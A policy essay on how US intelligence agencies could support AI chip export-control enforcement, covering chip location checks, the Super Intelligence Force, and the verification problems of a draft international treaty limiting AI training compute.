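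Chung doesn't discuss the risk that analysts will shape their findings to suit a policy. Analysts who sit with enforcement agents may start to see every odd purchase as smuggling, while pressure from trade officials could have the opposite effect. A judgement can also become more assertive as it moves towards policymakers, as reportedly happened when the State Department wrote a memo on Alice Huang based on a CIA report. The analysts' home agencies could reduce the risk by continuing to supervise them and decide their promotions. The unit could also record dissenting views and review listings that turned out to be wrong.

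### What has happened since the Action Plan

It was still unclear in February 2026 who should lead enforcement. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) asked whether the intelligence community was now "the best-positioned actor to underwrite enforcement credibility". They gave no firm answer but argued that enforcement might depend less on the wording of rules than on the intelligence supporting it.

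They also pointed out that the government had not decided what the controls were for, and the analysts' task depends on that decision. If the aim is to slow China's AI industry as a whole, they should count chips. If it is to keep chips away from the military, they should find out which laboratories use them, even if that leaves the total number of chips very uncertain.

There is no public sign that a unit like the one Chung proposed exists. The defence law of December 2023 had already provided for Commerce and the intelligence agencies to share staff. Chung suggested using the annual Intelligence Authorization Act to fund and oversee the work. Congress usually attaches this act to the annual defence bill, and it had not yet finished the bill for 2027. The authorisation acts for 2026 and 2027 may reveal little about what the agencies are doing, because the detailed spending is in classified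 annexes.

Allied cooperation has advanced further, though not in the form Chung wanted. In November 2026 the United States and its partners signed an accord under Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* says they promised stronger safeguards against the illicit transfer of AI technology. They also plan to share information on where supply chains need diversifying, which is much less sensitive than the names of suspected smugglers.

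### Checking a chip's location

The Action Plan also told Commerce to work with the White House and industry on location checks for AI chips, according to *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025). One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

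maximum distance = (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2) × 200 km

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 15 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because congestion or a roundabout cable route can also cause a delay. A smuggler could defeat the test by copying the chip's key to a device near the server, so the chip has to protect its key well.

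Tang and Tran report that early versions can locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai but may not be enough in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. They see the check mainly as a way to choose which chips to investigate, such as those that appear in the wrong country or stop responding. A chip that stops responding might be in China, or its owner might have switched it off for maintenance.

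Nvidia has developed software that can show which country a chip is in. Nvidia says the software can't disable a chip. The software appears to work only on Blackwell-class chips, which leaves out the H200s that Nvidia may now sell to China and the older chips that smugglers have already moved.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Secretary to require security features on exported AI chips, and the Secretary could choose any that reliably detect diversion. In April 2026 the House Select Committee was still urging Congress to pass it. Roll Call reported that month that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a group of export control bills, including some on advanced chips. Export Compliance Daily noted that critics worry foreign customers would switch to chips without location checks. But for BIS, a location record would have a big advantage over an intercepted message,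 because prosecutors could show it to a jury without exposing a spy or a listening post.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Since October 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has had a formal role in AI policy. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, to coordinate federal work on the technology. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists its leaders as Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, none of whom comes from the Commerce Department.

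The force's published tasks are mostly about AI companies, not chip smuggling. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force will review AI risks and how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents. Clayton said the force had 120 days to report, which would make its report due about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Two weeks after the announcement, Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, described the force's focus as using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. The force's report could still recommend closer work with BIS, and Clayton has the authority to lend it analysts and secure rooms.

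The Justice Department has since created its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, as the main contact for Clayton's group. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the task force will set priorities for AI cases and keep investigations from interfering with each other. If it treats chip smuggling as an AI matter, it could do some of the coordination that Chung wanted from the existing centre, but only for cases that investigators have already found.

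Clayton's two jobs also make the risk of biased intelligence more concrete. His force is supposed to keep America ahead in AI, and he told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". He also oversees the agencies that estimate how many chips China has, and those estimates affect how far ahead America seems to be.

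## What a treaty limiting AI would demand of intelligence agencies

Estimates of how many AI chips were in China at the end of 2025 range from 1.2 million to 3.3 million H100-equivalents. That range may be narrow enough for judging export controls, but it is too wide for an agency to check whether China had declared all its chips under a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would require such a check. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) because it could wipe out humanity. They accept that the political will for a treaty doesn't exist yet.

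### The draft's limits

The draft limits the total number of operations in a training run:

- More than 10²⁴ operations: banned
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴: allowed only if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty: banned above 10²³

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would have banned it. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

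An agency can't count operations from outside a building, so the draft also controls hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site under monitoring. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work together on a job. A group would also need monitoring if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which ten H200s would exceed. The computing-power threshold is about 47 times lower than the one in BIS's November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

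Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cheat with so few chips would be very slow. At half of the H100's top 8-bit speed:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

That speed is optimistic. At the rate DeepSeek reported for V3, the run would take almost six years.

### Three tasks, and the one that fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide checking such a treaty into three tasks. One is to keep monitored chips within the rules. Inspectors would have constant access to declared sites, aided by cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. They could also rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This works for a site of any size, although many small sites would cost more to watch than a few large ones.

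Monitors would also have to start tracking new chips as factories make them. They would have a short list of plants to watch, and the parties to the treaty could halt production at any plant they couldn't monitor. Taiwan makes most of the chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already admits international nuclear inspectors without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

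The remaining task is to find chips that someone has hidden, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to fail first as the limit falls. Satellite analysis is reliable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 625 times the draft's threshold. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and could run in an office. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be for checking another country:

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Satellite and aerial pictures | Power monitoring | Supply chain records | Whistleblowers |
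|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |

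The paper's ratings are judgements, not test results. The "very useful" rating for whistleblowers at 16 chips seems generous, because one or two people may be enough to run the two servers involved.

The problem would also get worse as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that needed 10,000 chips when the treaty began would need only 16 within six years. The draft therefore bans research that would make training more efficient, and the agencies would have to detect that research too. A few researchers with ordinary computers could break the ban without leaving anything a satellite could photograph.

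Agencies would have to watch people instead. The leading AI companies have an estimated 5,000 or so technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The draft treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Their work might expose secret projects, but it would also give China's Ministry of State Security, which already takes a close interest in the chip industry, a legitimate reason to meet the people in American AI most worth recruiting.

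Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out the first two tasks honestly, and do not settle how the United States would check China's domestic enforcement. If a government helped its own companies cheat, foreign agencies would have to watch the declared sites and the factories as well as search for hidden chips.

### Checking a declaration

Intelligence would be more useful once each party had made specific claims. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each party would hand over a register of its covered clusters, with their locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Each party would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors check a random sample of the listed chips. If 5 per cent of a large site's chips were missing, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per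 cent chance of including at least one of them.

Chips that never appear in the register are harder to account for. Suppose Nvidia's records show that a Chinese company bought 8,000 H200s, but the register lists only 5,000. The United States could ask about the other 3,000, and China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to explain. China might say that the chips burnt out before the treaty began. The draft counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, but nobody would have certificates for chips scrapped earlier, so ordinary failures could look like cheating.

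The timetable could also lead to unintentional violations. The draft gives parties 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but its appendix expects the smallest ones to take two years. For most of those two years, an agency that found an undeclared cluster of 30 chips would have to work out whether the host government was hiding it or had not yet found it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats national intelligence as one of six layers of verification. The others are security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, and interviews with staff. Ideally, each layer could reveal cheating on its own. But the layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they may not detect a cluster anywhere near as small as 16 chips.

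### What works without the other side's consent

Satellites are the clearest example of a method that needs no permission. An agency can also intercept messages, recruit human sources, break into computer networks and watch the black market for chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the effectiveness of relying on such intelligence is unclear and that third parties have trouble checking it.

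Aerial pictures, electricity records, inspections, cameras inside datacentres and open interviews with staff all normally depend on the host government.

Some supply chain records are available outside China. The United States can get Nvidia's sales records without asking China, and bank records might show who paid for the chips. But about half of China's computing power comes from chips made by Chinese companies, whose sales records are in China. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include financial intelligence. One is by Wasil and colleagues (2024), who would combine it with satellites, whistleblowers, monitoring of the illegal chip trade, and inspections of datacentres and chip factories.

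### What the nuclear precedents can support

In the nuclear test ban talks, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept at most three. They failed to agree, and in 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, but not underground tests, which were harder to detect. An AI treaty that followed this example would set its limit near the smallest cluster that agencies can find, not at 16 chips. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) proposes a limit closer to this, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It would ban clusters above 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s in 16-bit operations, though it would also require licences for much smaller ones.

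Scher and colleagues take their language on spying from the 1972 arms treaties. In the SALT I agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" or deliberately hide things from them. The phrase mainly meant satellites, and it let the United States rely on them in a treaty six years before the country publicly admitted to having photographic ones.

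The same promise makes less sense for AI, because the draft's definition of national technical means includes cyber and signals intelligence. A government can easily leave a satellite alone. But if the NSA broke into a Chinese datacentre to check its job logs, ordinary security software would interfere with verification, and encryption might look like deliberate concealment. The draft limits the promise to methods consistent with international law, but governments disagree about which kinds of hacking international law allows.

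Nuclear inspectors have also used intelligence from governments. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in North Korea. Its own samples had not matched the country's declaration, and American satellite images had pointed to the sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA later used satellite images and documents from member states in its investigation of Iran. Intelligence can help inspectors decide where to look, but the suspected government can still refuse to let them in.

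The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest for the chips themselves. Missile silos and enrichment plants are large and have few uses, and uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find after the equipment has gone, while a removed server leaves no comparable trace. Inspectors monitor over 700 nuclear facilities, whereas the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, mostly in ordinary commercial use. Chip factories are more comparable to enrichment plants, since both are few, expensive and hard to build in secret.

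### How certain a government would need to be

An agency that could count China's 2 million H100-equivalents to within 1 per cent, far more accurately than anyone has managed in public, could still miss 20,000. Those 20,000 could reach the draft's limit in 14 hours, and in a year they could do about 190 times as many operations as training V3 took.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much computing would be dangerous. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, argued in the 1980s that verification was good enough if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Military planners could estimate how many extra missiles would matter, but Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what size of training run would be dangerous, which is why they set the limits so low.

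Scher and Thiergart's more practical standard is that verification should make cheating at least a hundred times slower or more expensive. If agencies could find every cluster above 100 chips, a single hidden cluster would take at least 117 days to do a run that 10,000 chips could finish in 28 hours. That would meet the standard unless the cheater linked several hidden clusters.

### Accusing another government

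An agency must also avoid accusing an honest government. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a country is cheating. A source's report would appear 80 per cent of the time if it were cheating and 10 per cent of the time if it were not:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47 per cent

A fairly reliable report would leave the probability close to 50 per cent. A second, equally reliable report would raise it to about 88 per cent, but only if it came from a different informant.

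The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which should in principle settle such cases. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But if a satellite search wrongly flagged 1,000 buildings in one country, inspecting them all would take 50 years, so agencies would need other evidence to choose the sites.

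However, the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. China could therefore veto an inspection of a Chinese site. Even if it agreed, it would learn of the suspicion before the 24 hours began and so have plenty of time to remove two servers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, prevents such a veto by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

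Sources would be at risk too. The draft creates an office to receive intelligence in confidence, but it also requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. An American report about a secret Chinese datacentre would therefore reach the Chinese government. If the report included a floor plan that only six people had seen, Chinese investigators would have a short list of suspects. The draft also promises to protect whistleblowers' identities, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against filtering. It would be safer to let an agency give inspectors an address without saying why it suspects the site, but inspectors would then have to trust the agency or find their own evidence.

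There is reason to be careful about accepting an intelligence agency's conclusions without the evidence behind them. In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The inspectors had been able to examine the documents themselves, which they could not have done if an intelligence agency had given them only its conclusion.

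### Inspections and attacks

The register would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consolidating chips makes them easier to disable, and say the threat of this should discourage cheating. If a party had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, the draft would let it sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware as a last resort, without the Council's prior approval. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

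The register would add little about large datacentres, because private analysts already publish their locations, but it would reveal much more about smaller and military sites. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their missiles under the 1991 START I treaty. But they also had submarines at sea that could survive an attack, while a datacentre can't move and is easy to damage.

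A government might therefore hide some chips because it feared an attack, without intending to break the training limits. Past inspections justify some of this fear. In 1999, shortly after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that international inspectors had been visiting, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Hacking makes the problem worse, because an intruder who can read a datacentre's logs may also be able to shut it down, and the owner can't tell which the intruder intends.

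### Doubts and replies

Some of the strongest doubts about such agreements come from researchers who want them to work. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that inspectors who can't find hidden chips will monitor only the chips that governments choose to show them. Scher and Thiergart add that a determined government could afford to spread a training run over 20 sites of 5,000 chips, even if this raised the cost by 30 per cent.

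Scher and colleagues reply that a secret project needs many people, including technicians and suppliers, and that some of them may fear superintelligence enough to report it. Spreading out the chips also gives an agency more chances to find some of them. If each of 20 sites had an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 88 per cent. If a cheat split 10,000 chips into 625 groups of 16, a 1 per cent chance per group would make finding at least one almost certain, but a 0.1 per cent chance per group would make it only 46 per cent likely. Nobody knows which figure is realistic, and the chances wouldn't be fully independent, since the same security service would protect every group.

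The technology for checking what known chips are doing is also in doubt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that a state could probably get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Proponents answer that inspectors with physical access can make up for much of this, and that owners can switch off any chips that can't be verified. That is a good answer for an ordinary datacentre, but it is less convincing for one that belongs to an army or an intelligence agency, because the draft would give foreign inspectors less access there.

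The draft also lets owners keep running existing models, on the assumption that those models can't do much to advance AI research themselves. That judgement was about the models of August 2025, and it came with a warning that it might not last. Companies have since released much stronger models. If permitted models can now do substantial research, an agency would also have to find out what people were asking them to do.
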